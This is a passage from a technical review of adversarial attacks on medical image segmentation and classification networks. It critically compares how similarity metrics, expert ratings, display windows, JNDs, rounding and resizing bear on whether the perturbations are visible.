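By LPIPS, the frequency attack with a limit of 20 changes a scan about as much as random noise of 4 grey levels does. The attack's similarity score is 97.5 on UNETR and 94.2 on UNETR++, compared with 97.7 and 93.3 for the noise. People might not judge the two changes to be equally visible, because coarsening removes detail and can leave seams between blocks, while noise adds grain. Hanif (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models*, calls the frequency attack "imperceptible to human observers", but the 2023 experiments relied on LPIPS and example images and did not test any observers.

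### The same noise, scored differently

Random noise with a standard deviation of 4 had an LPIPS score of 97.7 in the UNETR experiments and 93.3 in the UNETR++ experiments. At a standard deviation of 8, the scores were 91.1 and 78.2. These differences are odd because neither the noise nor LPIPS, which compares the noisy scan with the original, depends on the network under attack. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps, since each scan has millions of voxels.

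The scans themselves must have differed by the time the researchers added the noise or calculated LPIPS. The most likely cause is preprocessing. If one pipeline spreads 400 Hounsfield units (the CT intensity scale) over 255 grey levels and another spreads 2,000, noise of 4 grey levels equals about 6 units in the first and 31 in the second. The larger noise would hide much more of the faint contrast between soft tissues. Different cropping or resampling could also change the score. Hanif and colleagues released code for UNETR but not for UNETR++, so the exact cause is unknown.

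As a result, similarity scores for the two networks are not comparable. PGD with a limit of 4 scored 98.9 on UNETR and 95.7 on UNETR++, but this doesn't mean that attacks on UNETR++ are easier to see. The same noise limit may even allow different amounts of noise in the two experiments, because a grey level may represent a different number of Hounsfield units in each. Comparisons between attacks on the same network are more reliable.

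### Six networks on four datasets

Malik and colleagues tested the frequency attack more widely in their 2024 benchmark, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*. They trained six networks on each of four datasets. Two of the networks were convolutional, two used transformers and two used Mamba, a newer design that handles long-range relationships with less computation. The frequency attack used blocks of 32 voxels.

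The table gives the average Dice over the six networks when the attacker had full access to each one.

| Scans | No attack | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Frequency, limit 20 | Frequency, limit 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, 30 scans | 77.1% | 55.5% | 35.6% | 54.5% | 20.9% |
| Abdominal CT, 1,112 scans | 77.9% | 47.8% | 30.0% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Head and neck tumours, CT/PET, 524 scans | 73.1% | 36.4% | 34.1% | 49.3% | 46.4% |
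| Heart MRI, 150 scans | 84.1% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 51.1% | 51.2% |

At the stronger settings, the frequency attack did more damage than PGD on abdominal CT and less on the tumours and the heart. The comparison also depends on the chosen strength. On the small abdominal dataset, with a coarsening limit of 20 and a noise limit of 4/255, the two attacks did almost equal damage on average, and PGD did more on four of the six networks. Random noise again lowered average Dice by only 0.7 to 2.3 points.

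When Malik and colleagues compared LPIPS at the stronger settings, the frequency attack generally kept the scans more similar to the originals than the pixel attacks did, and the single gradient-sign step kept them least similar. On heart MRI, however, similarity fell notably under every attack. There, PGD and a variant designed for segmentation kept the scans most similar, followed by the frequency attack and then the single step.

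Together, the Dice and LPIPS results favour the frequency attack only on abdominal CT. On the tumour scans it changes the image less but also harms the segmentation less, and on heart MRI PGD changes the image less and does more harm. Malik and colleagues don't explain the heart MRI result. The heart scans have only 28 to 40 slices, each 5 to 8 mm thick, which may make an attack that exploits patterns across many slices less effective.

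More coarsening also failed to lower average Dice on heart MRI, which was 51.1% at a limit of 20 and 51.2% at 30. PGD's curve is nearly flat there too, but probably because Dice could hardly fall further. Hanif and colleagues counted the background as one of the classes when they averaged Dice. If the benchmark did the same, a network that missed all three heart structures would still score about 25%, and one that missed both kinds of tumour would score about 33%. PGD with a limit of 4/255 had already reduced the averages to 25.0% for the heart and 36.4% for the tumours. A smaller limit might have been almost as effective, but the experiments didn't include one.

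### The damage done by low frequencies

Malik and colleagues then asked which parts of the perturbation caused the damage. They applied the cosine transform to the perturbation, kept only some of its coefficients, transformed it back and added it to the original scan:

x_filtered = x + IDCT( DCT(x′ − x) ⊙ M )

DCT and IDCT are the transform and its inverse, ⊙ is coefficient-by-coefficient multiplication, and M is 1 for the coefficients to keep and 0 for the rest. For a block of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, the filters kept either the lowest 8, 16 or 32 frequencies in each direction, a middle band, or the high frequencies.

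In the frequency attack, low frequencies caused most of the damage on every network. The lowest 32 frequencies in each direction make up only 4% of the coefficients, and their patterns take at least 6 voxels to go from bright to dark and back. The lowest 8 take at least 27 voxels, so they look more like faint, uneven shading than grain. In the pixel attacks, low frequencies also mattered most, though less clearly, and high frequencies did noticeable damage too on the larger abdominal dataset and heart MRI.

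The filter test doesn't show whether low-frequency changes do more damage than high-frequency changes of the same size, because most of the perturbation may have been low-frequency. The SSIM term could have encouraged this, since SSIM usually penalises fine grain much more than smooth shading, whether or not a radiologist would find the shading harder to see.

### From one network to another

The frequency attack's advantage was clearest when the attacker designed a perturbation on one network and used it on others. The table shows the average drop in Dice score, in percentage points, on the other five networks when Malik and colleagues designed the perturbation on a U-Net. It covers attacks with a noise limit of 8/255 or a coarsening limit of 30.

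| Scans | Single step | PGD | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, 30 scans | 3.4 | 1.3 | 43.4 |
| Abdominal CT, 1,112 scans | 6.4 | 2.9 | 49.1 |
| Heart MRI | 3.7 | 2.0 | 23.3 |
| Head and neck tumours | 12.7 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

Success on the small abdominal dataset required strong coarsening. Lowering the limit from 30 to 20 reduced the average loss there from 43.4 points to 11.0. The larger abdominal dataset showed no such drop. On the tumour scans, no attack transferred well, and the single-step attack generally did best.

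Malik and colleagues suggest that frequency changes affect general features of a scan that many networks rely on. Coarsening may instead simply remove information that any network needs. On the small abdominal dataset, perturbations designed on the U-Net lowered one Mamba network's Dice score by 57.7 points. Perturbations designed on that Mamba network itself lowered it by 60.6 points, so knowing the network's weights made little difference in this case.

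Random noise isn't an adequate control because it doesn't remove detail the way coarsening does. A better control would coarsen the coefficients to the same degree without using the network's gradient, but neither paper reports one. The scans may therefore have lost details that experts also rely on, and high LPIPS similarity wouldn't rule this out.

Malik and colleagues also tested the perturbations on SAM-Med3D, a promptable network trained on a large collection of medical volumes. The pixel attacks did not transfer to it. The frequency attack did more damage, but generally less than it did to networks trained on a single dataset.

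### Resistant networks and work from 2025

Training can greatly reduce the damage from an attack of a given strength. When Hanif and colleagues trained a UNETR on PGD examples, its Dice was 65.5% under PGD but 42.5% under the frequency attack. They trained another on the frequency attack, with an extra term that kept its outputs for original and altered scans close together. Its Dice fell only from 75.7% to 66.3% under the frequency attack, compared with a drop to about 32% for the ordinary UNETR. An attack on the resistant network would presumably need a more visible change to do as much harm.

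*Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes another frequency-based defence, which can supplement training on attacked images, and tests it on CT and ultrasound. In *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), Hanif, Naseer and colleagues introduced an attack that multiplies frequency components by noise instead of rounding them. They report that it loses little image information, needs less computation and transfers better between networks while maintaining perceptual quality. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* applies frequency attacks to ultrasound.

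## Comparisons of the metrics with each other, with attack success and with expert ratings

Papers on attacks often report only one or two measures of image change. An ultrasound study from February 2026 shows that the choice of measure can affect which of two attacks appears to change an image more. Other studies have compared the measures with attack success and with radiologists' ratings.

### Two attacks on thyroid ultrasound

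In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon attacked a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules. They used one image for each of 31 test nodules, at 256 × 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The attacks were untargeted and black-box. The attacker tried to minimize the Dice score against the correct mask, and could query the network 500 times per clip with different settings and see the resulting masks.

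One attack imitates speckle, the natural grain of ultrasound images. It generates smoothed random noise, concentrates it near the outline that the network currently draws and multiplies it by the brightness of the image:

x′ = clip( x · (1 + a · w · n) )

Here n is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and a is a strength between 0.03 and 0.20. The weight w peaks within 15 pixels of the outline and fades with distance.

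The frequency attack uses a Fourier transform to split the image into wave patterns. It then shifts the phase of the patterns in a middle frequency band by random amounts, which moves their light and dark stripes sideways. Each pattern spans the whole image, so the change does too.

| Average over 31 images | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in Dice, from 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
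| 95% confidence interval for the drop | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| SSIM | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| L2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| PSNR, calculated from the average L2 | 32.7 dB | 34.2 dB |
| L∞ | 0.27 (69 grey levels) | 0.09 (23 grey levels) |

The PSNR values assume one channel per image, so the RMSE is L2 divided by 256. The averages of the individual PSNRs could be somewhat higher.

The speckle attack changed the images less than the other attack as measured by SSIM, but more as measured by L2, L∞ and PSNR. The choice of measure therefore affects which attack seems better. An author who reported only SSIM could say that the speckle attack did more damage with a smaller change. An author who reported only L2 would have to say that the change was larger, which leaves open which attack has the better trade-off.

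Much of the disagreement probably arises because the attacks spread their changes differently across the image. The largest change in the speckle attack is about 12 times the RMSE, compared with 4.6 times in the frequency attack. For normally distributed noise spread evenly over 65,536 pixels, the ratio would be about 4.4. The frequency attack therefore seems to affect the whole image fairly evenly, while the speckle attack seems to leave much of it almost unchanged. If the speckle attack affected a fifth of the SSIM windows and left the rest unchanged, an average SSIM of 0.94 would mean that the affected windows averaged only 0.70.

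Texture also affects SSIM, which is sensitive in flat and dark areas. Random noise with the frequency attack's RMSE of about 0.02 would give an SSIM of about 0.98 on tissue whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a completely black area, the same noise would give about 0.54, even after clipping removed the negative values. The speckle attack can't lower SSIM in black areas, because it multiplies the noise by a brightness of zero.

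We don't know which change people would notice more. The speckle attack has high peaks close to the outline, where a clinician is likely to look, but natural speckle might hide them. Dietrich and McShannon describe this attack as visually subtle but did not test this with observers. They also note that the frequency-attacked images still looked different from the originals after denoising. This somewhat supports the SSIM ordering, although denoising itself changes an image.

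The speckle attack had a higher SSIM than the frequency attack and was also easier to undo. A light blur followed by a median filter recovered about 36% of the lost Dice, while none of the three defences in the study significantly improved Dice after the frequency attack.

### Similarity and attack success

The speckle attack lowered Dice by between 0.04 and 0.78, depending on the nodule. Averages can't show whether Dice fell most on the images that changed most. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) looked for a similar relationship in networks that classify medical images.

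The study tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on tissue slides, skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays. It ran seven untargeted attacks at five noise limits from 2/255 to 32/255, and applied each perturbation both to the network it was designed on and to the others in the same family. For each of the resulting 3,500 combinations, it recorded the attack success rate and the SSIM, PSNR and L2 of the perturbation.

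The table shows two correlation coefficients. Pearson's measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely their rankings agree. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship of that kind.

| Quantities compared | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Success and SSIM | −0.108 | −0.065 |
| Success and PSNR | −0.042 | −0.033 |
| Success and L2 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
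| SSIM and PSNR | 0.874 | 0.975 |
| SSIM and L2 | −0.960 | −0.975 |
| PSNR and L2 | −0.917 | −1.000 |

Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of how much the image changes, and that studies should report both. The recommendation is sound, but the coefficients are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

The study measured success as the share of images that the network misclassified after the attack, which is a problem because the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs without any further training on medical images. A network that guessed at random among the nine tissue types would be wrong 89% of the time before any attack. This may be why success was already high at the lowest perturbation limit and hardly rose at higher ones. For example, perturbations transferred between convolutional networks succeeded 75.5% to 79.0% of the time across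 all five limits. If success barely changes as the perturbation grows, the correlation between the two will be close to zero.

The experiment also pooled very different cases. Attacks transferred successfully between convolutional networks 52.8% of the time on chest X-rays and 95.4% of the time on skin images. Such differences add variation in success that has little to do with perturbation size.

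In the heart-symbol experiment of Bortsova and colleagues, pooling white-box and substitute-network results hides most of the relationship between the noise limit and the white-box attack's success. With full access to the network, the match with the small symbol improved with each increase in the noise limit, so the Spearman correlation between limit and IoU was 1 across the five limits. Adding the five results for perturbations designed on the substitute network lowers the correlation to 0.25.

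The strong correlations among SSIM, PSNR and L2 also need careful interpretation. All the images had the same size, so PSNR and L2 had to give the same ranking, apart from small effects of averaging. SSIM follows them closely partly because the noise limit varied sixteenfold, and a much larger perturbation usually scores worse on every measure. The two ultrasound attacks had similar L2 values, and SSIM ranked them in the opposite order to L2.

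We therefore can't assume that the near-zero correlations hold for segmentation. But in segmentation too, similarity alone can't show how harmful a perturbation is, as with the Gaussian noise on CT scans. A more informative test for targeted attacks would measure how image change relates to IoU with the target mask, for one network and one attack at a time.

### Reporting several measures

In October 2026, Dai and colleagues argued against using a single index to decide whether an attack is imperceptible, because indices can disagree and an attacker can optimise against them. Of the nine indices they used, six compare the attacked image with the original, two score the attacked image alone, and one compares whole sets of images.

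Their results on everyday photographs illustrate the disagreement. The table shows four untargeted attacks at a limit of 16/255. MI-FGSM, GRA and OPS are designed to transfer between networks. Success rates are averages over eight classifiers, including the one used to design the perturbation. MS-SSIM calculates SSIM at several image scales. NIQE estimates how unnatural an image looks without comparing it with the original, and FID compares the statistics of neural network features between two sets of images. Lower is better for LPIPS, NIQE and FID.

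| Attack | Success | PSNR | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 dB | 0.953 | 0.155 | 8.29 | 41 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.9 dB | 0.923 | 0.289 | 13.08 | 60 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 26.6 dB | 0.902 | 0.262 | 7.88 | 97 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 dB | 0.879 | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143 |

MI-FGSM scores better than GRA on PSNR, MS-SSIM and FID but worse on LPIPS and NIQE. OPS has the best NIQE of the four attacks and the worst score on every other measure of image change. A paper that reported only one metric could make either attack in these comparisons look less visible, depending on the metric.

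PGD appears to be the least visible attack on most of these measures, but it fails most often. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks at the same success rate. To succeed about half the time, MI-FGSM needed a perturbation limit of 22/255, while the stronger attack MDCSMEF needed only 6/255. For targeted segmentation, the equivalent would be to compare attacks that reach the same IoU with the same target mask.

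Even at equal success rates, how visible one attack appears relative to another depends on the metric. At a success rate of about 63%, the PS Attack had an LPIPS of 0.320, compared with 0.042 for a version of OPS with Dai and colleagues' added penalty. The PS Attack places its noise using an estimate of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that an average observer would detect. Its poor LPIPS could mean that this estimate works badly or that LPIPS penalises noise that people would miss, and only an observer study could show which.

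Researchers can optimise an attack against a metric directly, as in the frequency attack on CT scans, which included SSIM in its objective, or indirectly, through their choice of settings. Dai and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty separately for each attack to get the best imperceptibility scores on the same 1,000 images they used for evaluation, so some of the reported improvement may reflect this selection. Choosing the settings on other images would avoid this problem, and a measure not used to design or tune the attack would provide stronger evidence.

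Adding indices helps only if they measure different things, which PSNR and L2 do not. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their nine indices fully matches human perception, and they call human studies the natural next step.

### Agreement with expert ratings

*A study on the adequacy of common IQA measures for medical images* (Breger, Karner and colleagues, 2024) compared image quality measures with experts' ratings of two kinds of medical image. For chest X-rays, it used 2,018 versions of 444 reference images, produced with different processing settings, such as brightness, contrast, edge enhancement and noise reduction. Three consultant radiologists, a trainee radiologist and a senior radiographer rated each version against its reference from 1 (very poor) to 4 (very good) for general diagnostic purposes.

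The other medical images were photoacoustic. Photoacoustic imaging sends light into tissue and builds an image from the sound waves the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Two experts rated 1,134 reconstructions of test objects. For comparison, five volunteers rated two sets of distorted photographs, converted to greyscale. The table gives Spearman correlations with the average rating, ignoring the sign.

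| Measure | Photographs, first set | Photographs, second set | Photoacoustic images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SSIM | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| HaarPSI | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| VIF | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| VSI | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| NIQE (no original) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| BRISQUE (no original) | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

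LPIPS matched the expert ratings more closely than PSNR and SSIM did on both kinds of medical image, even though its network was trained on photographs. HaarPSI, which compares simple wavelet patterns in the two images, was among the best measures on all four datasets. These results suggest that attack papers should use HaarPSI, which they rarely do.

Breger and colleagues also report Kendall correlations, which are easier to interpret because they count pairs of images. On chest X-rays, these were 0.48 for PSNR, 0.50 for SSIM and 0.62 for LPIPS. Ignoring ties, PSNR puts a random pair of X-rays in the same order as the experts 74% of the time, SSIM 75% and LPIPS 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

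A metric that agreed with the ratings on one kind of image didn't necessarily do so on another. VSI, which gives more weight to the parts of an image likely to attract attention, tied for the best score on chest X-rays but had almost no relationship with the ratings of photoacoustic images. The metrics that don't use an original image were especially unreliable, though they come closest to the situation of a clinician, who has no original to compare against.

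*Benchmarking deep learning‐based low‐dose CT image denoising algorithms* cites studies of CT and MRI in which several measures, including VIF, followed readers' ratings more closely than SSIM and PSNR did. In the data from Breger and colleagues, however, VIF did worse than SSIM and PSNR. The images and distortions differed, so a measure that works for blurred MRI may not suit X-rays with altered contrast.

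Some variants of SSIM may be more suitable than the standard version. Prieto Renieblas, Turrero Nogués and colleagues (2017) found in *Structural similarity index family for image quality assessment in radiological images* that human readers were sensitive to changes in edges and texture. They recommend several variants that take these changes into account and simulate more than one viewing distance. The speckle attack on thyroid images alters texture close to an edge, so such a variant might give it a lower score than the standard SSIM of 0.94.

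All these correlations concern quality, though, and a change can be visible without lowering quality. The images in these comparisons also ranged from poor to very good, whereas an attacked scan usually stays close to the original. A measure can separate a badly blurred scan from a sharp one much more easily than it can rank several faint perturbations. Breger and colleagues separately tested measures on MRI reconstructions of steadily decreasing quality, and every measure that compared images with an original, including PSNR and SSIM, detected the decline.

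A rank correlation also can't be used to find the threshold at which a perturbation becomes visible. Even if SSIM ranked every image in the same order as the experts, that threshold could be 0.99, 0.94 or 0.82. Observer studies can measure the threshold more directly.

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that clinicians acquire a medical image to answer a specific question, and that a general quality rating doesn't show whether the image can answer it. Researchers could instead measure how well readers perform a task, such as outlining a nodule, on the original and attacked images. If the two outlines agree as closely as repeated outlines of the same image, the perturbation probably didn't affect the task.

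### Changes in radiomic features

Radiomic features are numerical measures of the brightness, texture and shape of a region in a scan. Oncology researchers use them to characterise tumours and predict how a disease will develop. In June 2026, Balli and colleagues used them to examine what adversarial attacks change in CT images.

The images showed a plastic test object containing faint cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. A U-Net-based network predicted where a cylinder was and how confident a human observer would be that it was present. Both attacks were white-box and untargeted. One was a single gradient-sign step with a limit of 0.001, and the other was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. The researchers calculated 93 features for each of 723 pairs of original and attacked images.

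Most features hardly changed. ClusterShade, a texture feature, changed the most. When an attack succeeded in changing the confidence score, ClusterShade rose by about 35% with the gradient-sign step and about 20% with the Carlini–Wagner attack. In attacks on the predicted location, it changed very little, but the gradient-sign step lowered a feature describing zones of similar grey by about 17%.

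If the images used a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.001 is only a quarter of a grey level, and the PSNR is at least 60 dB. A texture feature can therefore change by a third when pixel measures show almost no change. However, the percentage may exaggerate the effect because of how ClusterShade works:

ClusterShade = Σᵢ Σⱼ (i + j − μᵢ − μⱼ)³ · p(i, j)

Here p(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels i and j, and μᵢ and μⱼ are the average levels. Pairs brighter than average add to the sum and darker pairs subtract from it. Suppose the bright pairs contribute 10.2 and the dark pairs −10.0, so ClusterShade is 0.2. Raising the bright pairs' contribution by 0.07, less than 1%, would increase ClusterShade by 35%. A plain test object with fairly symmetrical noise could easily have a ClusterShade this close to zero.

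Balli and colleagues treated a feature as relevant if its average change differed by more than 3% between successful and unsuccessful attacks. With 93 features, some could pass this threshold by chance. The comparison is still useful because all the gradient-sign attacks had the same noise limit, so a larger limit can't explain why some succeeded. But the scans in the successful attacks may have had different textures before the attack, in which case the change in ClusterShade might not have caused the errors.

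The paper describes the perturbations as imperceptible, but its human observers rated the original scans, not the attacked ones. A change in radiomic features doesn't show that people would see a difference, because these features can capture information the eye misses. Radiomic features are more useful for checking whether a perturbation could affect other software that analyses the same scan. In a segmentation attack, this check requires calculating the features inside the same outline before and after the attack. Otherwise, they could change because the network's new mask covers different tissue.

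## How display settings and file formats change what can be seen

Measures such as PSNR and SSIM compare stored pixel values, but what a clinician sees also depends on the viewing software and screen. The same perturbation can be faint at one display setting and obvious at another. Saving or resizing the image can also weaken the perturbation or make it coarser.

### Display windows

X-ray and CT files usually hold more intensity values than a screen has greys. The clinician therefore chooses a display window, which is the part of the intensity range to show. Values below the window appear black, values above it appear white, and the software spreads the rest evenly over the greys:

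change on screen, in grey levels = 255 × change in stored value / width of the window

Suppose a perturbation changes a pixel by 2% of the full intensity range. If the display window covers the whole range, the pixel changes by 2% of the screen's grey levels, or about 5 levels. If the window covers only a quarter of the range, the same perturbation changes the pixel by 8% of the grey levels, or about 20 levels.

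A narrower window magnifies the perturbation and the scan's natural noise by the same factor, so the perturbation may still be hard to see where the noise is strong. But in smooth areas, a change that was too faint to see can become visible. Where image values fall outside the window, the perturbation usually disappears.

This matters for the heart-symbol attack, because its later experiments used a limit of 2% of the range. Bortsova and colleagues judged visibility only at the default window settings, and they acknowledge that other settings might reveal the noise to observers.

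### One noise limit, different changes in Hounsfield units

CT intensities are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a fixed scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. *Stochastic tissue window normalization of deep learning on computed tomography* (2019) uses a standard soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 HU, which is 400 HU wide.

Segmentation software often clips the scan similarly before the network receives it. *Building Universal Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis with Spatially Adaptive Networks* (2023) clips abdominal scans to between −175 and 250 HU, following the published procedure for Swin UNETR, a transformer-based network. A noise limit of 2% of this range is 8.5 HU. In the soft-tissue window, that is 2.1% of the grey range, or 5.4 grey levels, so the display barely magnifies the noise.

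Other tasks need wider ranges. *Automated Multiclass Cardiac Volume Segmentation and Model Generation* (2019) clips heart scans to between −200 and 500 HU, and *Automated Chest CT Image Segmentation of COVID-19 Lung Infection* (2020) clips lung scans to between −1,250 and 250 HU. The table shows how a 2% limit would look in the soft-tissue window and in a bone window 1,500 HU wide.

| Clipping range | 2% of the range | Soft-tissue window | Bone window |
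|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen, −175 to 250 HU | 8.5 HU | 5.4 grey levels | 1.4 grey levels |
| Heart, −200 to 500 HU | 14 HU | 8.9 grey levels | 2.4 grey levels |
| Lungs, −1,250 to 250 HU | 30 HU | 19.1 grey levels | 5.1 grey levels |

The same nominal limit therefore allows more than three times as much change on the lung scans as on the abdominal ones. A limit of 8/255, as in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, would be 13 HU with the abdominal range and 47 HU with the lung range. For comparison, *BAT-RM* (2026), on software that outlines cervical cancer for radiotherapy, gives tumour values of 20 to 60 HU. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) notes that clipping ranges vary a lot between CT studies, even for a single task such as segmenting liver tumours.

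Clipping can also hide how much the original scan would have to change. Suppose the software clips to −175 to 250 HU and rescales to between 0 and 1. Air at −1,000 HU then becomes 0, and an attack might raise it to 0.02. To produce that value by changing the original scan, the attacker would have to raise the air to −166.5 HU, a change of more than 800 HU. The air would still look black in the soft-tissue window, but in a window from −1,250 to 250 HU it would brighten by more than half of the greyscale range. A CT study should therefore measure the change in Hounsfield units on the original scan or leave the clipped voxels unperturbed.

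### Just-noticeable differences

A difference of five grey levels can look different from one screen to another, and on an uncalibrated screen it may also look different in dark and bright areas. DICOM, the standard for medical image files, addresses this by specifying how bright each grey should be. The DICOM Standards Committee's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026) bases these brightness values on the just-noticeable difference (JND), which it measures in luminance for a given pattern under given viewing conditions.

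The DICOM Grayscale Standard Display Function lists 1,023 luminance levels from 0.05 to about 4,000 candelas per square metre (cd/m²), each one just-noticeable difference (JND) above the last. One JND is a change of about 2.4% near 1 cd/m² but only about 0.7% near 120 cd/m², because the eye is more sensitive to relative changes in bright areas. A calibrated screen spaces its greys so that each step in pixel value covers the same number of JNDs.

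A perturbation can be expressed in the same unit:

JNDs = N × d / W

Here N is the number of JNDs between the screen's black and white, W is the width of the display window, and d is the difference between the lighter and darker parts of the perturbation. If an attack brightens some pixels by ε and darkens their neighbours by ε, then d is 2ε.

*Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* (Sund, 2022) cites a recommended range of 1 to 350 cd/m² for diagnostic screens, which contains 582 just-noticeable differences (JNDs). Each of the 255 grey-level steps on such a screen is therefore about 2.3 JNDs. The table applies the formula to several noise limits, assuming that neighbouring pixels change by the full limit in opposite directions.

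| Largest change to a pixel | JNDs, full range shown | JNDs, a quarter of the range shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 4.6 | 18 |
| 1.3 grey levels (lowest heart-symbol limit) | 5.8 | 23 |
| 5.1 grey levels (main heart-symbol limit) | 23 | 93 |
| 8 grey levels | 37 | 146 |

In Sund's experiment, ten observers judged whether faint bars on a plain grey patch were vertical or horizontal. They were right 75% of the time at a contrast of about 0.5 JNDs when the bars had the spacing used in the DICOM function. With bars one pixel wide, they needed nearly 5 JNDs to reach the same accuracy.

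On a plain grey background, fine grain that varies by one grey level in each direction would be close to the threshold. The main heart-symbol limit could produce grain at almost five times that threshold, even with the whole intensity range on screen. This is a rough upper estimate, because PGD doesn't push every pixel to the limit or alternate neatly between light and dark, and a chest X-ray is not plain grey.

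No published study appears to have measured an attack on medical images in just-noticeable differences (JNDs), the steps of the DICOM grayscale display function. The closest work, *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (Akan and Akbas, 2021), adds noise to everyday photographs until a network's output changes. It defines the JND by that change, so it doesn't show what a person would notice.

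### What the DICOM test pattern leaves out

The function describes a very simple task. The observer looks at a striped square on a uniform background with the same average brightness. The square is two degrees wide, or about 9 mm at a distance of 25 cm, and has four light-dark cycles per degree. The DICOM Standards Committee recognises that this target is academic, and says that an image containing many brightness levels and patterns will not generally have brightness steps that look equal.

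The most important omission for attacks is texture, which can hide a perturbation. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a map of estimated just-noticeable differences (JNDs) that allows larger changes where the image has strong local contrast. A similar map for a chest X-ray would probably allow more change around the ribs and blood vessels than in the air beside the body. But the map was developed for photographs, and nobody seems to have tested it with radiologists viewing attacked scans.

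A perturbation that covers the whole image may be visible at a lower contrast than the DICOM function suggests. In the model of vision behind the function, the eye can combine information from up to 15 cycles of a pattern, while the standard square contains only eight. However, the eye is less sensitive to very gradual changes in brightness, which might help hide the low-frequency shading that the frequency attack produces on CT scans.

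In the model, sensitivity is also lower for fine diagonal patterns than for vertical or horizontal ones. A one-pixel checkerboard is essentially a diagonal pattern, which may be one reason the checkerboards of 6 grey levels in *Understanding SSIM* were so hard to see, although Sund's results for one-pixel bars suggest they should be visible.

The DICOM function covers only greyscale images, so it can't be applied directly to attacks on colour photographs of skin or the eye. Hospital screens also don't always follow it. *Performance characteristics and quality assurance considerations for displays used in interventional radiology* (2018) reports that six of the ten screens measured deviated from the function by more than 20% for at least one step, typically near the darkest or brightest greys.

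### Rounding

Image files store whole numbers, so saving an attacked 8-bit image at 8 bits removes any change of less than half a grey level, including the smallest perturbations in Rony and colleagues' work.

The same change could survive in a file with more grey levels. One 8-bit grey level corresponds to about 16 steps in a 12-bit file and 257 in a 16-bit file, so a change of 0.34 grey levels is about 5 steps at 12 bits and 87 at 16 bits.

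The conversion from stored values to Hounsfield units (HU) can also limit which changes a file can record. *CT-VDETR* (2026), a study of injury detection on CT, describes how software multiplies each stored value by a slope and adds an intercept. If the slope is 1, the file can record only whole Hounsfield units, even with 16 bits per voxel. With a clipping range of −175 to 250 HU, a change of 0.34 grey levels is 0.57 HU, which rounds to 1. A change of 0.26 grey levels is 0.43 HU, which rounds to 0 and disappears.

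Converting a scan with finer steps to 8 bits has a less predictable effect. Suppose an attack adds 0.34 to a pixel with a value of 100.4 on the 8-bit scale. The pixel now rounds to 101 instead of 100, whereas a pixel at exactly 100 would still round to 100. If the fractions are evenly spread, about a third of the pixels change by a whole grey level and the rest don't change. The average change stays the same, but the pattern becomes noisier and might no longer produce the target mask.

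This could happen in the heart pipeline, which converts the scans to PNG files. PNG allows 8 or 16 bits per value. At 8 bits, each grey level would cover 2.7 HU, so adding 1 HU to every voxel inside the clipping range would change the stored values of only about 36% of them.

Screens round values as well. When an 8-bit screen shows the full range of a 12-bit X-ray, about 16 stored values share each grey. A change of 5 stored values would leave roughly two-thirds of the pixels looking the same. If the clinician narrows the window to 256 stored values, every pixel inside it changes by 5 grey levels. A perturbation in the file can therefore be largely invisible on screen until someone adjusts the window.

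### Resizing

Researchers often compute attacks on shrunken images, while clinicians read the full-size ones. In the heart-symbol study, the originals had 16 times as many pixels as the attacked images. To use such an attack in practice, an attacker would need a full-size X-ray that becomes the attacked image when the software shrinks it.

If the software averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, the attacker can add the same change to all 16 pixels in a block. The PSNR stays the same and L2 becomes four times as large, but it may matter more that the grain is now four pixels wide. The original pixels are 0.175 mm across, so at life size one light-dark cycle would measure 1.4 mm, compared with 0.35 mm for single-pixel grain. The wider cycle is much closer to a spacing that people see well, that of the DICOM test pattern, which is about 1.1 mm at a viewing distance of 25 cm.

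In Sund's experiment, making the bars four times as wide lowered the threshold almost tenfold. A perturbation that seemed subtle on the reduced X-ray might therefore be much easier to see on the full-size one, even though no pixel changes by more than before. Zooming in on the reduced image could have a similar effect.

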